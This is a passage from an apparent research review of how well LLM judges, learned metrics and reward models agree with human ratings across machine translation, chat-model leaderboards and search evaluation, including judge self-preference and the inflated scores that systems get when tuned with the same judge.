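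Gemini 3.6 Flash beat every reference-based metric in the table without seeing a reference, so weakness on segments is not inherent in LLM judges. We don't yet know how much of the change since 2025 comes from better models, but researchers could find out with fairly little work. The 2025 scores and human ratings are public, so anyone can compute PDP for GPT-4.1 and chrF on the 2025 data. Running GPT-4.1 on the 2026 translations would show how it compares with newer models on the same test.

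## Chat models: where judges agree on rankings and where they do not

In translation, people and judges score the same outputs, so WMT's organisers can measure agreement at both levels on one set of data. Most tests of chat judges use votes from Chatbot Arena as their human evidence. The releases that researchers first used included the winner of each contest but not the request or the answers, so researchers couldn't run judges on the outputs people had voted on. They ran each judge on other requests instead and compared its ranking of models with the ranking from the votes.

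### Forty-eight judges and one leaderboard

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges this way. They took 500 difficult requests from Arena Hard, a public benchmark, with answers from 63 chat models. Eight of the judges were *reward models*, which are learned metrics for chat, trained to score an answer as people would. The other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways:

- **Number:** score the answer from 0 to 100.
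- **Label:** choose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".
- **Probability:** say whether the answer is good. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no".
- **Comparison:** compare the answer with one from a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4.

They turned each judge's scores into rankings using the mean, the median, the win rate and the Bradley–Terry model. The human reference, a Bradley–Terry ranking from about 300,000 votes on difficult English requests, covers 59 of the 63 models. The table gives Kendall's tau between that ranking and the Bradley–Terry rankings from some of the judges.

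| | Number | Label | Probability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B with labels and win rates, had a tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about 91% of model pairs as humans did. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

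The wording of the prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Mistral Large was among the best judges when it gave numeric scores, but the worst of all 48 when it gave probabilities. Those probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so tiny differences between them decide which system wins each comparison. Averaging the probabilities instead raised its tau from 0.37 to 0.73. Across all the language-model judges, however, the aggregation method made no significant difference.

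Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two answers. The judges that did best on RewardBench were not always the best at ranking models. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tests use different requests and slightly different prompts. Developers also try to make their reward models do well on RewardBench, which may inflate some of those models' scores.

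### Decisive judges and biased ones

Some judges give more extreme win rates than people do, a tendency Gera and colleagues call *decisiveness*. To convert human win rates into the judge's, they fit a cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. At α = 1, the two win rates are equal. At α = 2, a human win rate of 80% becomes a judge win rate of 90%, and at α = 5 it becomes 98%.

Mistral Large and GPT-4o had an α, which measures decisiveness, of about 5.5 when they chose labels. Llama 3.1 8B had an α of 0.6 when it gave probabilities, so it understated the differences between models. More decisive judges tended to rank models better (the correlation between α and tau was 0.55), and they can separate two models with fewer answers.

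High decisiveness has two possible explanations. People with different tastes vote on Chatbot Arena, which moves human win rates towards 50%, while a judge applies the same preferences throughout. A judge may also detect superficial signs of a strong model and reward them every time. The large differences between judges support the second explanation, but the data aren't enough to confirm it.

After allowing for decisiveness, Gera and colleagues computed each judge's remaining bias for or against each model. Each judge's biases had a standard deviation of between 6 and 14 percentage points of win rate. Many judges shared the same biases. Most favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

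Judges with larger biases tended to agree less with the human ranking of the models (the correlation between the size of the biases and tau was −0.56). This is partly true by definition, since bias and tau both measure how far a judge departs from the same votes. Some of the biases may also not be errors, because the judges and the voters saw different requests. Athene-70B, for example, may really have been better on the requests in Arena Hard.

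### Models of similar quality

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, used twelve language models to judge 18 chat models, again with Chatbot Arena as the reference. They found that a judge's agreement with the human ranking depended on the requests. When Qwen2.5 72B chose between pairs of answers, its ranking had a Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 0.49 on requests from AlpacaEval, an older benchmark, and 0.84 on requests from Arena Hard. All twelve judges did better on Arena Hard than on AlpacaEval in this pairwise format.

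The aggregation method also mattered more than it did for Gera and colleagues. When Llama 3.1 70B scored answers to the AlpacaEval requests one at a time, averaging its scores gave a correlation of 0.56, while fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them gave 0.88. Most of the scores were nearly equal, so the averages barely separated the chat models, but small differences between answers to the same request still carried information.

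To see how well judges order similar models, the team recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs whose human ratings were close. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, tau dropped by about 25 points for models about 40 rating points apart, which means the judge put roughly one more pair in eight in the wrong order. People prefer the better of two models that far apart in only about 56% of contests.

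Deutsch and colleagues saw a similar drop for ROUGE on summaries, where noise in the human rankings was a possible cause. Noise is a weaker explanation here, because Gao and colleagues left out every pair whose human confidence intervals overlapped. A correlation above 0.9 across 18 assorted models is therefore weak evidence that a judge can compare two versions of one model, which is a common use of judges.

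Gao and colleagues also ranked the twelve judges in two ways on one set of answers from AlpacaFarm, which records both human preferences and the model behind each answer. The first ranking was by how often each judge picked the answer people preferred, and the second was by how well each judge ordered the models. The two rankings differed substantially. The second was very similar to the ranking from the Chatbot Arena comparison, although the requests and models were different. This is stronger evidence than the RewardBench comparison that the two measures rank judges differently, because both rankings used the same answers and human preferences.

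### Five judges on the same 4,000 votes

A newer Arena release includes the requests and answers, so Han and Kim could show five judges the contests that people had voted on. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Based on the earlier work, they expected weak agreement on single answers (a median kappa below 0.6) but stable rankings (a median tau above 0.8).

The 4,000 contests covered 33 pairings of nine models. Each judge saw every contest with the answers in both orders, and a changed choice counted as a tie. The table is sorted by kappa. Its third column is estimated from kappa and the judge's tie rate, assuming that votes and verdicts split evenly between the left and right answers.

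| | Kappa | Ties | Matches the voter when it picks a winner | Tau | Pairs of models in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 15% | 70% | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 18% | 69% | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13% | 64% | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 12% | 63% | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22% | 54% | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

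The median kappa was 0.22, as low as expected, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the rankings were not stable. Leaving out GPT-6 Luna raised the median tau to 0.78, still below the threshold. The results were similar for English and other languages.

Kappa somewhat understates how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim had excluded contests in which the voter declared a tie or called both answers bad, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. Even in contests where Flash-Lite picked a winner, it differed from the voter about three times in ten, but it put only two pairs of models in the wrong order.

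Agreement on single outputs and agreement on whole systems put the judges in the same order, apart from two ties on tau. If the two were unrelated, that would happen about once in 30 times. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but five judges are a small sample, and one of them is far behind the others on both measures. The practical difficulty in this study is that a small difference in kappa can accompany a larger difference in ranking errors. Sonnet's kappa is only 0.05 below Haiku's, but Sonnet puts four more pairs of models in the wrong order.

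The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku did, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better predictor of votes. However, the judges' settings differed: Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little. Luna's poor result may therefore come from the setting and not the model. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the three Claude judges' results. They say they dropped it because of a hosting problem.

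### How much chance can do with nine models

Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same tie rates and rates of agreement with voters as the real judges but disagreed with voters at random. All five taus are within the range that these simulated judges produced 95% of the time.

An example shows why even a tau of 0.17 passes this check. Suppose people prefer one model to another in 60% of contests. Ignoring ties, a judge that matches the voter 54% of the time at random would prefer that model in

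0.54 × 60% + 0.46 × 40% = 50.8%

of contests. There were only about 120 contests per pair, so the judge's win rate would vary by around four points through chance alone. The remaining 0.8-point lead is too small to show up reliably. For a judge that matches the voter 70% of the time, the expected win rate is 54%, which is easier to detect, though still far from certain for a single pair. Combining each model's results against all its opponents helps, but nine models form only 36 pairs, and one misplaced model changes several of them.

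Values of 0.89 for one judge and 0.67 for another are not enough to conclude that the second judge is biased, although the check doesn't show that the judges' errors were random.

### Repeating the comparison with a second judge

People without human ratings often check one judge's result with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim tested this safeguard on the 23 pairs of models for which the human preference was statistically significant, using the three cheaper judges, which come from different developers. They counted a judge as reaching a conclusion about a pair if its preference was significant, and two judges as confirming each other if both reached the same conclusion.

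| | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that match people's |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Luna | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched people's, compared with 90% of those that another judge confirmed. The gain comes entirely from Luna, because the other judges did not confirm most of its mistakes. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other did not help, since both made the same single mistake. Using Luna to check Haiku would have removed 15 correct conclusions out of Haiku's 23 and kept its one mistake.

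Someone without human ratings also can't tell which of these cases applies. Agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite. Frequent disagreement is more useful because it shows at least one judge is unreliable, but only human ratings can show which one. A vote among all five judges didn't solve the problem, since its tau of 0.78 was below that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

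### When judges agree with one another

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), from the company that runs Chatbot Arena, used a larger panel of twelve models to judge 1,460 English contests from 2026. According to Han and Kim's summary, the judges agreed with one another much more often than with the voter. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. Guessing would match about half of the votes, so unanimity among the judges was only weak evidence of what the voter preferred.

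Some benchmark papers cite agreement among judges as evidence that their results are sound. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade 23 models, including themselves, on 74 questions from examinations for Brazilian judges. The paper reports that the graders' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means all the rankings are identical. It concludes that this validates the use of LLM judges for the benchmark, although no people graded the answers.

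The 23 models' average grades ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10, and such wide differences make it easy to agree on their order. The confidence intervals overlapped among the top five, where the order matters most. All the judges had the examiners' official marking guide. When a model wrote answers with the guide in view, the judges gave it 9.96 on average, which confirms that they recognise answers that follow the guide but doesn't test whether they would notice a legal error the guide doesn't cover. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that judges may all reward formality or length, and they recommend human grading of a sample.

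*Magis-Bench* and the Arena results are compatible, because judges can agree almost perfectly on how to rank models that differ greatly in quality and still share preferences that voters don't have. Accurate judging and shared preferences both raise W, so W can't be used to tell them apart.

*Auto-Arena* (2025) uses a committee of language models that discuss each contest before choosing a winner. The resulting ranking of 15 models had a correlation of 0.92 with human preferences. This is direct evidence of agreement with people, though for so few models the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.97. *Decentralized Arena* has all the models judge one another to reduce the influence of any single one. Pooling can cancel out preferences that differ between judges, but not those that most of them share.

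An earlier paper, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024), had language models mark answers to trivia questions. It found that judges could agree with people on a high percentage of answers and still give very different scores. Suppose people mark 80 of 100 answers as right. One judge accepts all 80 and eight of the wrong ones, so it gives a score of 88. Another rejects eight of the right answers and all the wrong ones, so it gives 72. Both agree with people on 92% of the answers, yet their scores are 16 points apart. Such judges can still rank models correctly, but their scores are not good estimates of the models' accuracy.

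### Do judges favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, and *family preference* is its tendency to favour answers from other models by the same developer. Arena reports that judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. If people preferred a model's answers in 40% of contests, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge. Most of the twelve judges also favoured related models.

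Without human ratings, a judge's self-preference is hard to distinguish from the quality of its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that researchers usually measure self-preference by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers. But an impartial judge will also score its own answers higher if they are better. The paper therefore uses separate "gold" judgements to estimate each answer's real quality.

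A weak judge can also appear to favour its own answers. If it can't solve a problem, it may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and some of those will be its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for judge quality and found that only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that stronger ones often showed more self-preference.

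Gera and colleagues found no consistent self-preference. They could test for it only when the judge was also one of the ranked models, which gave them 20 combinations of language model and prompt format. Four showed significant self-preference, three of them with Llama 3 70B as the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B, the bias was 16 points when it chose labels and zero when it gave numbers, so whether a judge seems to favour itself can depend on the prompt.

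Han and Kim measured how much more often each judge favoured a developer's models than voters did. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with ties counted as half a win. Developers are listed by how highly people ranked each one's best model.

| Judge (developer) | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (Google) | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
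| Haiku (Anthropic) | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

Flash-Lite, Sonnet and Opus all appear to favour their own developers, but Flash-Lite's figure is weak evidence of family preference. Haiku, which Anthropic made, favours Google's models almost as much as Google's own Flash-Lite does. Both judges give extra credit to the developers people ranked highest and less to those people ranked lowest, as decisiveness would produce. Unlike Gera and colleagues, Han and Kim didn't correct for decisiveness.

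Luna's preference for Anthropic is also difficult to interpret. People ranked Anthropic's three models last, so a judge that chose at random would give them a higher win rate than people did and give Google's models a lower one. Luna was close to random on single contests, which could explain much of its first and last columns. Random choice can't explain why Luna also gave Alibaba and Mistral lower win rates than people did, since their models were in the middle of the human ranking.

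The evidence is better for the judges Sonnet and Opus. Both ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while people ranked it seventh. Random errors would narrow the gaps between models but would be unlikely to move one model up three places under both judges. The higher rank could reflect family preference, or both judges could be giving credit for something in Claude Opus 4's answers that voters overlooked.

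### Noisy votes and mistaken voters

A single vote may be a poor standard for testing an LLM judge, because another user might have chosen the other answer. Suppose that 70% of users would prefer the first answer in every contest. A judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single vote only 70% of the time, and two users would agree only 58% of the time. We can't tell how close Arena's 60.6% is to the highest possible figure without repeated votes on the same contests.

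This reply weakens three of the results above, because the voters may be partly responsible for the low kappas, for the contests in which all of Han and Kim's cheaper judges disagreed with the vote, and for the contests in which all twelve of Arena's judges disagreed with it. None of these results shows how often the judges were wrong.

But noise in the votes can't explain why Flash-Lite agreed with them so much more than Luna did, since both were compared with the same votes. Noise also can't easily explain why Luna reached the wrong conclusion on seven of the 23 pairs of models with a significant human preference, because random differences between voters mostly average out over a hundred or more contests. Nor can it easily explain why agreement fell for similar models in Gao and colleagues' study, which kept only pairs with a clear winner in the votes.

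Another reason to think that noise isn't the whole explanation is that a reward model Arena trained on millions of its votes predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Random noise is unpredictable, so at least that part of the prompted judges' disagreement with voters must be systematic.

Arena uses the reward model to give new models a provisional rating before enough people have voted. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, the correlation between the provisional and final rankings was above 0.98. The reward model also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 rating points apart. That figure includes pairs much further apart, so accuracy is probably lower for gaps just above 10 points. At a 10-point gap, people prefer the better model in only about 51% of contests. The provisional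 ratings also use human votes for all the models already on the leaderboard, so they don't show how well the reward model would rank a full set of models by itself.

Voters may also share a mistaken preference, such as for confident or attractively formatted answers, and more votes would not remove it. A reward model trained on those votes would learn the same preference and still predict the leaderboard well. In that case, Opus and Sonnet may have agreed less with voters because they gave more weight to correctness. Han and Kim raise this possibility but could not test it because they had no independent assessment of the answers. Arena now publishes a second leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

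## When systems are built or tuned with the judge

Developers use judges to build systems as well as to compare them. They pick the candidate output with the highest judge score, filter training data by that score, or train a model to increase it. Agreement measured on older systems may not hold for a system built this way, because the judge scored its outputs highly and some of those high scores were mistakes.

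### How selection turns random error into bias

Suppose a system writes n candidates for each input and submits the one with the highest judge score. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the judge's random error has one of σ. Both are normal and independent, and the two scales match. If c is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, then on average

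rise in the judge's score = c × √(τ² + σ²)

rise in true quality = c × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

error in the selected output's score = c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

For 20 candidates, c is 1.87. If τ and σ are both 1 point, the judge's score rises by 2.64 points, of which 1.32 are real improvement and 1.32 are error. Selection raises the average error from zero to 1.32 points, and adding test segments doesn't reduce it, so the error becomes a system bias.

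A rival system that doesn't use the judge might be 1.5 points better than the first system was before selection. After selection, the rival is still better by 0.18 points, but the judge scores it 1.14 points lower. More random error makes the judge overrate the first system further. With σ at 2 points, selection adds only 0.8 points of quality and 3.3 points of error. A judge with large random errors and no bias can rank ordinary systems well, as judge A did earlier, and still badly overrate a system that uses it to select outputs.

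Evaluating with a second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If the two judges' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second judge's scores retain half of the bias, or 0.66 points, and still wrongly place the tuned system 0.48 points above the rival. Likewise, if an LLM judge's scores vary from run to run, only the errors it repeats carry over to the evaluation.

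The judge's agreement with human ratings on other systems' outputs does not change. In a test of 20 systems that includes the tuned one, only 19 of the 190 pairs of outputs for each input involve the tuned system. Those 19 comparisons are also less sensitive to the bias than the system averages are. Agreement on whole systems therefore fails before agreement on single outputs, and it does so for the system the developer most wants to evaluate.

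### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation systems commonly use a judge in two ways when they produce a translation. One is *reranking*, in which the system generates many candidates, scores each with a reference-free metric, and outputs the highest-scoring one.

*Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding* uses a reference-based metric to choose a translation when no reference exists. The system generates several candidates, scores each one using every other candidate in turn as the reference, and outputs the one with the highest average score. Suppose three candidates say that a meeting "is on Tuesday", "takes place on Tuesday" and "is on Thursday". If the metric gives 0.9 to the first and second, 0.8 to the first and third, and 0.7 to the second and third, the averages are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the system outputs the first candidate. The method favours candidates that are similar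 to many of the others, as measured by the metric.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidate translations per segment with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to choose among them. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over 14 language pairs. Greedy decoding produces a single translation by choosing the most probable next word at each step.

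| Metric used for MBR decoding | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had selected. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL also rated each other's selections above the greedy translations, so a researcher who selected translations with one and evaluated them with the other would have reported an improvement.

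By human ratings, however, selection with a single metric was no better overall than greedy decoding. The raters used MQM to mark errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding may tend to select translations that are fluent but inaccurate. Choosing the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics was significantly better than greedy decoding. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations even when only one metric was used. Selection can therefore improve translations, but the score from the metric used for selection is a poor guide to how much.

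*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *metric interference* for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, for both tuning and evaluation. In the paper's English–Chinese test, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points but lowered chrF by 3.5 points. For ordinary systems, a 1.2-point COMET gain would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time.

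The disagreement was much less visible on single segments. COMET and chrF still agreed on which translation was better for about 63% of segments, compared with just over 70% when the improvement came from a larger model instead of COMET. Using metrics to filter training data caused milder interference. Each metric was biased towards the model trained on data selected with that metric, but scores on most metrics improved with filtering.

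At WMT 2024, the Tower-v2 system used COMET for MBR decoding. It ranked first on all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

WMT publishes an automatic ranking of translation systems before the human results are ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their ranking, AutoRank, might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding. To reduce this risk, they averaged five scores for most language pairs: two from the LLM judge GEMBA-ESA, run on different models, and three from the learned metrics MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL.

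The averaging did not prevent the problem. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in AutoRank on 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers had trained it with XCOMET-XXL and a version of GEMBA as the reward. In the human ranking, it was in the top group on only three of those 15 pairs (English–Italian, English–Korean and Czech–Ukrainian). The table shows some of the pairs on which AutoRank placed it first. A range means that the differences within it were not statistically significant, and the human translation counts as a competitor.

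| | Place in the human ranking | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The collapse on Egyptian Arabic probably has another cause, since many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead and the metrics didn't penalise it. The other results fit a bias from training with the metrics, although nobody has published a version of the system trained without them for comparison. The training may also have really improved the system's translations. Among the systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best on 10 language pairs.

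In2x, which used MBR decoding, came second in AutoRank on English–Japanese but between 9th and 16th in the human ranking. Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and reranking, came fourth in AutoRank on English–Chinese but first in the human ranking. Knowing that a system used a metric to choose its outputs is therefore not enough to tell whether its score is inflated, or by how much.

AutoRank also helped decide which systems people would rate. A system that the metrics scored too low could be left out of the human evaluation, and its automatic rank then became its official result.

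### Relevance labels and circular evaluation

In document retrieval, the judge labels documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and a system scores well if it ranks the relevant ones near the top. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly competition for search systems, has traditionally paid people to label the documents. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes a tool that prompts GPT-4o to do this instead.

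The argument for such tools starts from evidence that system rankings are stable. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Ellen Voorhees compared labels from different human assessors. Any two assessors' sets of relevant documents overlapped by less than half, but the resulting system rankings had an average Kendall's tau above 0.9. If people can disagree this much without changing the ranking much, an LLM's disagreements with people may be harmless too.

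Tests on past systems support this. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMBRELA's labels agreed only moderately with human labels on five years of TREC data (a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50), but on one standard measure its rankings of systems had a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 with the rankings from human labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found a tau of 0.89 on TREC's 2024 systems and concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones.

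However, disagreement between assessors is harmless only if it doesn't favour particular systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay from Laura Dietz's group at the University of New Hampshire, gives an extreme case. If the official relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-search method, BM25 gets a perfect score however good it actually is. An LLM judge comes closer to this case as developers build its judgments into their systems. The judge passes a test on today's systems, developers adopt it because it improves retrieval, and it then ranks systems partly by how closely they imitate it.

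Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated widespread adoption of the judge UMBRELA within systems. They reordered the results of every system in the 2024 competition by UMBRELA's labels, then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human ranking.

| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after reordering |
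|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Reordering improved the systems' human scores, so the judge was a useful component, but using it this way made its evaluations less reliable.

The fall in tau overstates the bias somewhat. Reordering every system by the same labels makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank with any judge, especially with human labels for only 27 queries. Agreement among the top 20 was already poor before any reordering. A real entry gives more direct evidence of the bias. To exploit the automatic evaluation, Clarke's team pooled documents from 15 preliminary searches and ordered them by GPT-4o's judgements. The entry came 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human ones.

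### Judges and systems that share components

Meng and colleagues turned eight rerankers, programs that reorder search results, into judges by converting their scores or answers into relevance labels. Each judge then ranked nine systems: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each reranker. The judges tended to rank the system with their own reranker highest, followed by those with rerankers from the same family. As in the BM25 example, part of this preference follows from the setup, because a reranker places the documents it rates as relevant first.

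These judges would have passed an ordinary validation. On TREC's 2022 data, the judge built from the reranker Rank1-14B had a tau of 0.937 with the human ranking of submitted systems, compared with 0.905 for UMBRELA. The judge's high tau on other developers' systems therefore did not show how it would rate the reranker it was built from.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, uses Llama 3.3 70B to check each sentence against its cited documents and against a list of *nuggets*, which are questions and answers that a good report should cover. The researchers built a system called Crucible on the same language model and gave it increasing knowledge of the judge. They tested it on 19 report requests for which people had written all the nuggets without an LLM's help.

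Crucible normally generates its own nuggets. When it discarded sentences that failed the judge's citation check, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it received the official nuggets, it covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both advantages, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. This is a limiting case, since real systems can rarely guess every nugget. But Crucible guessed some official nuggets without help, and guessing is easier when an LLM has drafted the official list.

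Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements, but they had little human evidence on the reports. Team members compared two reports and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. In TREC's 2025 round, the citation check raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the variants that used it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different 2025 task, human scores for the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Comparing across tasks is indirect, but it suggests that the judge's scores no longer distinguished between methods that human scores could still tell apart.

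### Reward-model accuracy and results after training

Chat developers use judges most heavily in training. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs, which is how often it scores the better of two prepared answers higher. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a "proxy gap" between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting model.

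A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it trains another model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight reward models built on strong models and well matched to the model they trained. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the best trained model. The correlation between accuracy and the trained model's score was −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. When the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers instead of for training, the correlation was 0.35.

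Some reward model benchmarks are better than others at predicting the quality of the models trained with those reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with GRPO on prompts in several languages. The reward models' accuracy on the general multilingual benchmark M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' quality, while their accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%.

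*R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The accuracy of the choice alone was only weakly related to the results of training. A stricter score that also assessed the reasons correlated at 0.947 with those results on HelpSteer3. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may reward the same bad reason in the answers that training produces. *R-Align* and *Personalized RewardBench* each find that its own proposed measure predicts results best, so tests by other teams would make these findings more convincing.

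An error that barely affects accuracy on prepared pairs can become common during training. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that end with a long disclaimer, and such answers appear in 1% of the benchmark's pairs. The error can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. But training rewards the disclaimer whenever the model being trained writes one, so that model may eventually add it to every answer.

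### Safeguards and the errors they leave

The usual safeguard is to evaluate with a judge that developers did not use for selection or training. This avoids errors that only the development judge makes, but not errors that both judges make, and learned metrics share many errors because they have similar designs and training data. Pombal and colleagues compared metrics on the pairs of 2024 systems that included Tower-v2, which had used COMET. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) was 0.828 for COMET, 0.820 for XCOMET and 0.822 for MetricX. It was only 0.596 for chrF, which is less closely related to COMET. An unrelated judge may be poor in general or biased against the tuned system.

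Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations made without COMET, and then applied it to the tuned system. The main version raised SPA by only 0.0001 on all pairs and by 0.007 on pairs of strong systems. Better-chosen metrics and training data raised SPA on all pairs to 0.866, but the team found that combination by trying several on the test data. Any such correction keeps the errors that all the metrics share.

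Dietz and colleagues recommend running evaluations on platforms that hide the judge's prompts and nuggets from developers. This stops developers from copying them directly, but a system can still resemble the judge by accident if both use the same language model or learned from similar text.

Fresh human ratings of the new system are the strongest safeguard, because they can reveal errors that all the automatic judges share. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a TREC project that tests judges on each year's new systems and keeps the official results secret until the evaluation is over. This works only if the official results come from people, but in one of the three 2025 tasks they came from Auto-ARGUE running on Llama 3.3. On that task's main score, UMBRELA's prompt agreed with the official ranking better with Llama 3.1 (tau 0.54) than with Qwen2.5 (0.47), while Qwen2.5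 did better on the other two tasks. The differences are small, but a shared model family could explain them.

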